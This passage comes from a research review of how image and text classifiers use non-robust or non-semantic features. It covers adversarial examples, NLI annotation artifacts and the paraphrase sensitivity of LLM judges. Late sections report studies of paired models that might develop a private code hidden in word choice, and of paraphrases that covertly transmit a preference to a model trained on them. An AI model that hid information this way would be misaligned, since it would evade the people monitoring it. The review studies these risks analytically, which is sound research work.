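| Dog | cat | −0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Dog | dog | −1.1 | 25% | 0% |

If the label "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times feature is 0.1 in the random-target version. The feature predicts the label only weakly, but in the same direction as in ordinary photographs, so a network that learns it will do better than chance on them. In the fixed-target version the average is −0.9, so a network that uses the feature learns that a high value means "dog" and will get ordinary photographs wrong. Leakage of robust features therefore can't explain success in the fixed-target version.

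Goh estimated the leakage on CIFAR-10 using ten simple features that are provably robust. A classifier trained on these features alone scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs after random-target training and 6.81% after fixed-target training, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The random-target network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. After subtracting 10% for guessing from both CIFAR-10 scores, the leaked features could account for about a quarter of the network's success. The true share could be higher, because a deep network may extract more from the leaked features than Goh's linear classifier did.

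The fixed-target version also shows which kind of pattern the new network learned, because a network that had learned the visible content would label an ordinary cat "deer". The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted label for 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which depends less on non-robust features. A network trained on those images gave the correct label for only 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%.

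These figures also address Goh's worry about mixed features. Altering a mixed feature would change only its useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

However, the balance between the two kinds of pattern depends on the settings. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target test with a smaller network and larger alterations. With one way of limiting the alterations, the new network gave the correct label for 33.2% of photographs and the shifted label for 27.3%. With another, it gave the correct label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%, so it followed the visible content more often than the faint patterns.

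### Mislabelled images and adversarial bugs

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test images. Wallace concludes that this experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs, including its mistakes.

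Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their claim. A mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Learning the first network's features helps the new network classify ordinary photographs only if those features predict the class.

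An experiment by Nakkiran supports this reply. Nakkiran altered images to fool one network while keeping ten others, trained in the same way, on the correct answer. The alterations fooled the intended network about 99% of the time but a freshly trained one less than 2% of the time. In the fixed-target test, networks trained on these images scored only 2.8% and 2.5% on ordinary photographs, under two ways of limiting the alterations. The first network had assigned all these images to their new labels too, so imitating it isn't enough to score well on ordinary photographs. The experiment also shows that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise.

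Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this difference into a measurement. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a quirk of one network without adding or removing a predictive pattern. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They then averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, and compared the two averages:

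score = distance between original and altered image ÷ typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes

Distance here is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two classes are the image's original class and the one the attacked network now assigns. A score near 1 means that the other networks also assign the altered image to a different class, while a score near 0 indicates a bug.

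The table gives the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The limit applies to each pixel value separately and is measured in steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Limit on the change | Network's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 steps | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 steps | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 steps | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks exploited bugs, while nearly all the strongest changed patterns that other networks also use. Low accuracy under attack therefore does not by itself measure how much a network uses non-semantic information.

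Crawford and colleagues checked that low scores go with a lack of predictive patterns. In their own relabelling experiment, networks scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they used Nakkiran's method to make alterations that other networks would ignore, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. The examples made by Nakkiran's method were also more fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, they kept their target label 4% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary adversarial examples.

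The measure assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same predictive patterns. If only the attacked network had learned a predictive pattern, the measure would misclassify that pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will fail for some networks and datasets, and that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum.

### Why this is availability and not reliance

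The relabelling experiment shows that a network can classify at least 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly by learning non-robust features. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy comes from those features. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both the faint patterns and the visible cat, and a network may be able to recognize the cat from either.

Measuring reliance would require removing the faint patterns from ordinary photographs and testing the same network again. Ilyas and colleagues came close to removing these patterns when they built a "robust" training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The resulting image should contain the features that this network uses, and any other features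 should be unrelated to the label. An ordinary network trained on these images scored 85.4% on ordinary photographs. Under attacks of half the usual size, it scored 48%, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images.

The removal was incomplete, however. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure, the new network's accuracy fell to 2.0% under 8-step attacks, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only to 61.6%. Over 90% of the successful attacks on the new network scored above 0.1, so the network had probably learned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images.

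Adversarial training gives another indication of how much a classifier relies on non-robust features. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%, a loss of about 5% of the original accuracy. But this compares two networks, one of which was trained to use fewer non-robust features. The ordinary network might do much worse if it lost those features without being retrained.

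Under attacks of the usual size, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0%, so it never classified by the visible content when faint patterns conflicted with it. This result overstates the network's reliance on the natural patterns over visible content, because an attack can make those patterns stronger than they are in any ordinary photograph and may also exploit bugs.

### Filtering out everything but fine detail

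Filtering can also isolate faint content without an attack. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths. Broad, low-frequency waves form large areas of colour, and narrow, high-frequency waves form fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used a high-pass filter to remove all but the highest-frequency waves from images. Networks trained and tested on the filtered images reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet, using content nearly invisible to people. Accuracy was still over 30% with the opposite, low-pass filter, which reduces images to blobs of colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on unfiltered images.

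The fine detail is invisible partly because its contrast is low. Yin and colleagues displayed it by subtracting each image's average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation of its pixels. If people can name the object in the rescaled image, the network was using semantic information too faint for the eye to see. Asking people to label the rescaled images would show how much of the 50% is of this kind.

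The 50% also measures how much information is available, since these networks had nothing else to learn from. Yin and colleagues trained another network on low-pass-filtered images, and it scored 70.8% on ImageNet, a loss of 7% compared with the ordinary network. The two filters may not cut off at the same frequency, but the comparison suggests that a network trained without the finest detail can largely make up for its absence.

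Non-robust features can occur at low as well as high frequencies, so removing fine detail does not remove all the patterns that an attack can exploit. Yin and colleagues found that the alterations that fool an ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, though with more high-frequency content than natural images have. For an adversarially trained network, the alterations were concentrated in the low frequencies.

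Networks can rely on particular sets of frequencies to recognise some classes. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) ranked the frequencies for each class by how much removing each one raised a network's error. Networks could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats from the top 5% alone. When the researchers kept only those frequencies in images of other classes, the networks tended to label these images "container ship" or "Siamese cat" too. The useful frequencies could be high or low and correspond to texture, shape or colour. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the search to networks trained on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes. Networks with such shortcuts did well on tests that largely preserved texture, but worse on artistic renditions.

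### The same test on biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and retinal scans. They altered only images that the first network classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate.

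Networks trained on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five sets, including 59.2% on the tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%. An adversarially trained network scored slightly higher on the same X-rays, at 83.7%.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the new networks must have used only non-robust features. That is too strong for the tissue slides, because random targets allow leakage and there was no fixed-target version. The conclusion may be safer for the pneumonia images, which have only two classes. If the target always differed from the true class, every healthy image became "pneumonia" and every pneumonia image became "healthy", which is the same as using fixed targets.

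They also tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on corrupted copies of the test images, with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage.

| | Tissue, clean | Tissue, corrupted | Retina, clean | Retina, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The corruption test is closer to a measure of reliance because it changes the images but not the network. The ordinary network lost 72% of its accuracy on tissue and 67% on retinal scans, while the adversarially trained one lost 40% and 16%. The corruptions must have damaged some visible content too, since both networks lost accuracy. The ordinary network's much larger loss would be expected if it relied heavily on faint patterns that noise and blur destroy, but its training may also have prepared it less well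 for degraded images in general. Mouton and colleagues note that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap, and that they did not test images from independent sources, such as other hospitals.

### Unaltered photographs that mislead a network

Most of this evidence and some of the criticism come from images that researchers had altered. In one such criticism, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only in supervised training, where people supply the labels. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. They gave the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

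| Correct network | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Ordinary only | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Adversarially trained only | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The ordinary network is 5.7 percentage points more accurate, but on 14.3% of the images one network is right and the other is wrong. As with the hospital watermark, the difference in accuracy is small because changes in both directions partly cancel out.

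Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images "jammed" because they think non-robust features drown out the visible evidence in them. To test this, they filtered out high frequencies and retested the ordinary network. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed images, but fell from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had originally got right.

Some of this recovery would probably occur without any jamming. Zhang and colleagues selected the jammed images because the ordinary network got them wrong, so no edit could lower its accuracy on them. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 0.52, so many of the images may be borderline cases where almost any small change would change the answer. A useful baseline would replace the adversarially trained network with a second ordinary one and repeat the test on the images that only the second network gets right.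 If filtering corrected as many of those, the 31.8% would not be evidence of non-robust features.

Another experiment tested whether the misleading detail works in other images. Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in 0.17% of cases, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues infer that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of the image it came from. If so, it differs from the patterns in the relabelling experiment, which a network could learn from one set of images and recognise in another.

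Jamming also depends on the exact framing of the photograph and on the network. Cropping 2% from the edges of each image and resizing it removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the jammed sets for different network designs typically shared less than 15% of their combined images.

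## Text classifiers: incomplete inputs and paraphrases

Non-semantic information in text is usually visible to readers. For example, a reader can see the word "nobody" but has no reason to treat it as evidence for a label, while a classifier may have learned that the word usually accompanies a particular one. Researchers have two main ways to measure how much a classifier relies on such associations. They can withhold the part of the input that the task depends on and count how often the classifier still gives the right label, or they can reword the input without changing its meaning and count how often the classifier's label changes.

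### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

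The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Two groups tested this by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied writing, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network.

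The clues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, many used a negative word such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a neutral label, they often added a purpose or an adjective, which tends to make these hypotheses long. For an entailment, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, because "animal" and "outdoors", which appear in their example about the two dogs, are among the words most typical of entailments in SNLI.

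Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets. Their classifier was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on six, and chose that label every time on the other four. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for classifiers that read both sentences (80.6%). A typical hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most readers would accept without a premise. Poliak and colleagues note that a classifier that uses world knowledge this way is at least understanding language, even if it isn't doing the intended task.

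### What a classifier does with both sentences

These scores measure how well a classifier can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They reveal a flaw in the data. A classifier can get 67% of the test right while ignoring one of the two sentences, so a classifier's score on the test doesn't show that it compares them. But these scores come from classifiers trained only on the hypothesis, and a classifier trained on both sentences may or may not use the same clues in the hypothesis.

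Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three classifiers that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such classifiers rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

The figures are also consistent with less reliance on these clues. A classifier that only copied the hypothesis-only one would have scored zero on the hard pairs. The easy pairs accounted for about 72% of the correct answers, but they also made up 67% of the test. Some of the gap between 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard pairs may have other causes, because a pair with an unusual hypothesis may be harder in other ways.

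Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose 300 SNLI pairs that simpler classifiers had labelled correctly, most of which were likely to have clues to the label in the hypothesis. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis, so any clues in it still pointed to the old label. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which was set in a green field, and the new premise put her in the Sahara.

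They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, on both sentences of each pair and then tested it. It scored 91% on the ordinary test pairs and an average of 73% across the six kinds of label change in the rewritten ones. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the kinds but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger nevertheless describe the results as consistently above 70%. The 42% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 pairs. Neutral hypotheses often contain extra details, and the network may have kept predicting neutral from those details even after the new premise confirmed them.

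So in most of these conflicts, RoBERTa's predictions followed the relation between the sentences rather than the clues in one of them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that classifiers given the full input may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

### Guessing the missing part

Modern language models complicate the test because they can sometimes infer what the experimenter has withheld. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer choices from multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right answer for 55.7% of the items in ARC, a set of school science questions on which random guessing would score about 25%.

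Balepur and colleagues then read 180 passages of reasoning that three of the models had written before answering. Some passages relied on shallow clues. One model, given a choice of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model answered incorrectly.

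In other passages, the model tried to reconstruct the question. Its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when the answer was wrong. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these passages passed three standard checks. Accuracy on an incomplete input can therefore come partly from sensible inference from meaning, and to that extent it overstates how much non-semantic information is available.

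### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

Paraphrase tests avoid this difficulty by leaving all the semantic information in place. The basic score is

paraphrase invariance = share of inputs that keep the same label after rewording

and the flip rate is one minus this. Neither requires the true labels. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), for instance, a language model labelled job tasks as exposed to automation or not. When the researchers reworded the model's instructions in three ways, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels stayed the same.

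Some of those changes might have happened without any rewording, because language models can give different answers to the same text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges, which are language models that evaluate the answers of other models. With identical prompts, their verdicts flipped at rates between 2.9% and 7.6%. A rerun therefore serves as the baseline:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on an exact rerun

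A paraphrase can also shift the meaning, in which case a changed label may be correct. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) criticises an earlier NLI test, in which simple classifiers changed 15–17% of their predictions, for not verifying that the paraphrases kept their meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a language model screened the paraphrases and people then checked about 1,250 pairs, agreeing in 92–98% of cases. If the remaining 2–8% differed in meaning, they alone could produce a flip rate of a few per cent.

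The paraphraser is another source of error. It is usually a language model that tends to use certain words and sentence patterns, so every reworded text may share a style that the originals lack. A classifier that reacts to this style will look sensitive to wording in general. Using several unrelated paraphrasers would help to separate sensitivity to one paraphraser's style from sensitivity to wording in general.

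High invariance also doesn't prove that a classifier understands the text. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction, so a good test includes some edits that change the meaning and should change the label.

### How far wording moves a judge

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) includes most of these controls. The judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then ruled the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the record the same and reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or gathering the exceptions at the beginning. Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved six aspects of the policy, including the force of its rules and the list of exceptions. For contrast, the researchers also replaced a strict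 policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Flips on exact rerun | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

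Rewording affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts more than GPT-5.4-mini's, even though Haiku flipped only 4.3% of its verdicts after rewording and GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7.9%. GPT-5.4-mini flipped nearly as many in the baseline, when nothing had changed, while most of Haiku's flips were due to the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no excess flips over its baseline.

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that today's judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The lenient policy flipped at least 32% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, while the largest excess for any judge and any kind of rewording was 10.4%. Moving the exceptions to the front may also make them more prominent, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, so it may not be purely a change of wording. The results also depend on the policy. Among the four smaller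 judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording the first policy and the most affected by rewording another.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much larger effects. They wrote the instructions for various judging tasks in five ways and measured agreement between the resulting scores with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

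Exact reruns gave a kappa of 0.89, and people who followed the differently worded instructions reached 0.80. Across the five wordings, the judges' kappa averaged 0.40 in the main results table but 0.24 in the text. It was highest, at 0.69, when judges scored whether an answer followed from the evidence, and lowest, at 0.26, when they decided whether a reply in a conversation was good.

Part of this drop may come from changes in meaning. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. People gave pairs of instructions an average of 76 out of 100 for how far they required the same task. Kappa also counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as full disagreement, though this can't explain the low agreement on yes-or-no questions. The people in the study faced the same differences in wording and still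 agreed far more often, so the judges seem unusually sensitive to wording. However, their correlation with human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between wordings.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers. Eight were typed decision models, classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Seven were ordinary language models. In the most striking result, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42% when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

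That figure is hard to interpret. Both answers were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite may well make an answer less clear, in which case a judge is right to choose the other one. Some rewrites changed the choice of almost every language-model judge and others almost none, as one would expect if some had made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgements of the same texts could settle whether they did.

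Swapping the order of the two answers is a cleaner test because it leaves their wording intact. It produced an excess flip rate of up to 24% in the decision models. In the language models, the rate was 37% and 21% for two from 2024 but at most 6% for five from 2026. Changing only the layout of the text changed about 5% of a decision model's verdicts. The newer language models also penalised answers that the researchers had padded with extra words, though that may be sound judgement.

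Lukassen and colleagues also show how much the rerun baseline matters. The typical decision model had a lower plain flip rate than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but a lower excess flip rate in only three, because the language models changed more verdicts by chance.

In most of the tests, the changes mainly flipped verdicts the models were unsure of. Decision models flipped 30% of verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception and flipped confident verdicts too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found a similar pattern in NLI. When a change in presentation made a judge switch labels, the new label was whichever of the other two more human annotators had chosen in 91.7% of cases on SNLI and 87.4% on MultiNLI. Many flips therefore seem to occur on pairs that people also find ambiguous.

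### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

A paraphrase test can also check an explanation method. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, for translating these numbers into words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

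Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text written by another model, which brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

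A description can do well on this score without being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, the choice between two synonyms conveys something unrelated to the meaning of either word. The description would then read like an explanation, but the useful information would be in word choices that a person would ignore.

To look for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs, or translated them into French, then passed the new versions to the second model. Paraphrasing should break a code based on word choice, shuffling should break one based on order, and translation would probably break either. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly from its original 0.6–0.8, and the drop did not grow during training. The second model's reconstruction therefore depends mostly on what the descriptions mean.

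Two harsher rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims and one that condensed the description to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a code, because these rewrites also remove content. A random baseline would make the result easier to interpret. If deleting the same amount of text at random lowered the FVE less than removing the contradictions did, the contradictions would contain information that a reader would dismiss as noise.

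The researchers expect that enough training would produce a code. In early experiments without the preliminary training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Even in the successful runs, the writing steadily got worse.

A description can also pass the paraphrase test and still be wrong. The descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a mistake can still help the second model because it indicates the right country and subject, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that information. Deleting false claims related to the passage hurt the rebuilding more than deleting unrelated ones, although the results were noisy.

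The FVE is thus a poor measure of how far a reader can trust the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs at several points in the text. They also tested whether descriptions revealed facts known from an experiment's set-up. Results improved during training, but sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

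### Paraphrases that pass on a preference

Two paraphrases can have the same meaning but differ in ways a model can learn from. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it to name its favourite animal.

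For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases of the same sentences by a model with no stated preference. Copies trained on paraphrases by the model with a stated preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison copy. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant. The effect was about as large when the sentences insulted the animal, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

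The evidence comes from one small model. Another model rechecked samples of the paraphrases and rejected only about 2% as unfaithful. The researchers inspected paraphrases that it had flagged but did not have people check the paraphrases as a whole, so slight differences in meaning may remain. If the accepted paraphrases did preserve the original meaning, their wording carried information about the paraphraser that neither the filters nor the researchers' comparison of word frequencies detected.

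The choice of paraphraser matters because the information here came from the paraphraser itself. If a copy of the model under study rewrites the test inputs, it may add patterns to which that model is especially responsive, and rerunning the original inputs would not reveal them. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that a hidden code in someone else's text would survive paraphrasing.

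## Adversarially trained classifiers and their more readable gradients

If a network is hard to understand partly because it uses patterns that people cannot see, adversarial training might help by discouraging it from using them. The best-known evidence is pictures of input gradients, which look like objects for adversarially trained networks and like static for ordinary ones. Few researchers have tested whether people also understand adversarially trained networks better.

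### What an input gradient shows

An input gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which some output of the network changes as that pixel gets brighter. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is 3. Displaying these numbers as a picture gives the simplest kind of saliency map. The output may be a logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities, or the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For one image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

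Ordinary training minimises the average loss L over images x with labels y. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause with a small change δ from an allowed set Δ:

E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Each training step searches for a harmful change and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed loss gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradients of ordinary networks had no coherent pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would notice. The researchers also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the images than in adversarial training (about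 15 times as large on CIFAR-10). The altered images often looked like members of another class when the target was an adversarially trained network, but like noisy copies of the original when it was an ordinary one.

A simplified classification problem from the same paper suggests why the gradients differ. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.04 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of that average, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that depends on it to nearly zero. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so adversarial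 training produces a classifier that relies on it and stays at 95% accuracy.

Both classifiers are linear, so each one's gradient is its list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread across thousands of nearly useless features, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on the one strong feature. If that feature were an object's outline, the robust classifier's gradient would look like the outline.

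Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments on gradients "only exploratory". Two years later, the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims that robust networks are close to human vision still rested mostly on visualisations.

### A pilot study with altered digits

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already run a small study with people. Their method was gradient regularisation, a relative of adversarial training that adds a penalty for large gradients:

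loss + λ × sum of the squared entries of the loss gradient

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers altered images of digits until networks misread them, then asked 11 people what the altered images showed. Each person saw 30 images, ten for each of three networks, without being told the original digit. For each image, they named the two labels that a reasonable classifier would most plausibly choose, or answered that no label was plausible.

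| | Handwritten digits, ordinary network | Handwritten digits, regularised network | House numbers, ordinary network | House numbers, regularised network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People chose the attack's target first | 2.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Network's mistake counted as reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% | 63.3% | 81.5% |

Each percentage is based on about 55 judgements. The p-values for the second row were 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

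A mistake also counted as reasonable if the person could not recognise the image. The attack on the handwritten digits continued until the network gave the target label or the change reached a limit, so a network that was harder to fool probably received more heavily damaged images. That alone could raise its score in the second row. Altering the ordinary network's images by the same amount would have provided a baseline.

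The study did not include an adversarially trained network, and its participants judged altered images rather than using gradients to work out how a network behaves. Judging by eye, Ross and Doshi-Velez found an adversarially trained network's gradients only slightly more readable than an ordinary network's, and much less readable than a regularised one's. They trained their network against a one-step attack, which is weaker than the repeated attack that Tsipras and colleagues used, and this may explain the different impressions.

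### Removing the pixels that a gradient marks

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warned that a clear picture need not be an accurate description of a network. They therefore replaced visual judgement with an automatic score, computed on CIFAR-10:

1. They used a network's loss gradient to rank the pixels of every image by importance.
2. They replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with a constant value.
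3. They trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy.
4. They compared the result with a random baseline, which removed the same number of pixels in random order.

If the gradient marks important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. A companion test removed the least important pixels first, which should lower accuracy less than random removal.

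The scores rose with the strength of the attack used in adversarial training. The only exception, in the companion test, was the plain gradient of networks trained against attacks limited by overall length. Networks with higher scores were generally less accurate on ordinary photographs.

The random baseline makes this better evidence than pictures, but the new networks in step 3 learn from whatever pixels remain. The score therefore measures how much class information the marked pixels contain rather than how much the original network relies on them. A rule that ignored the network and marked the object in each photograph might also beat random removal, but Kim, Seo and Jeon did not include one.

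### Training a network to have readable gradients

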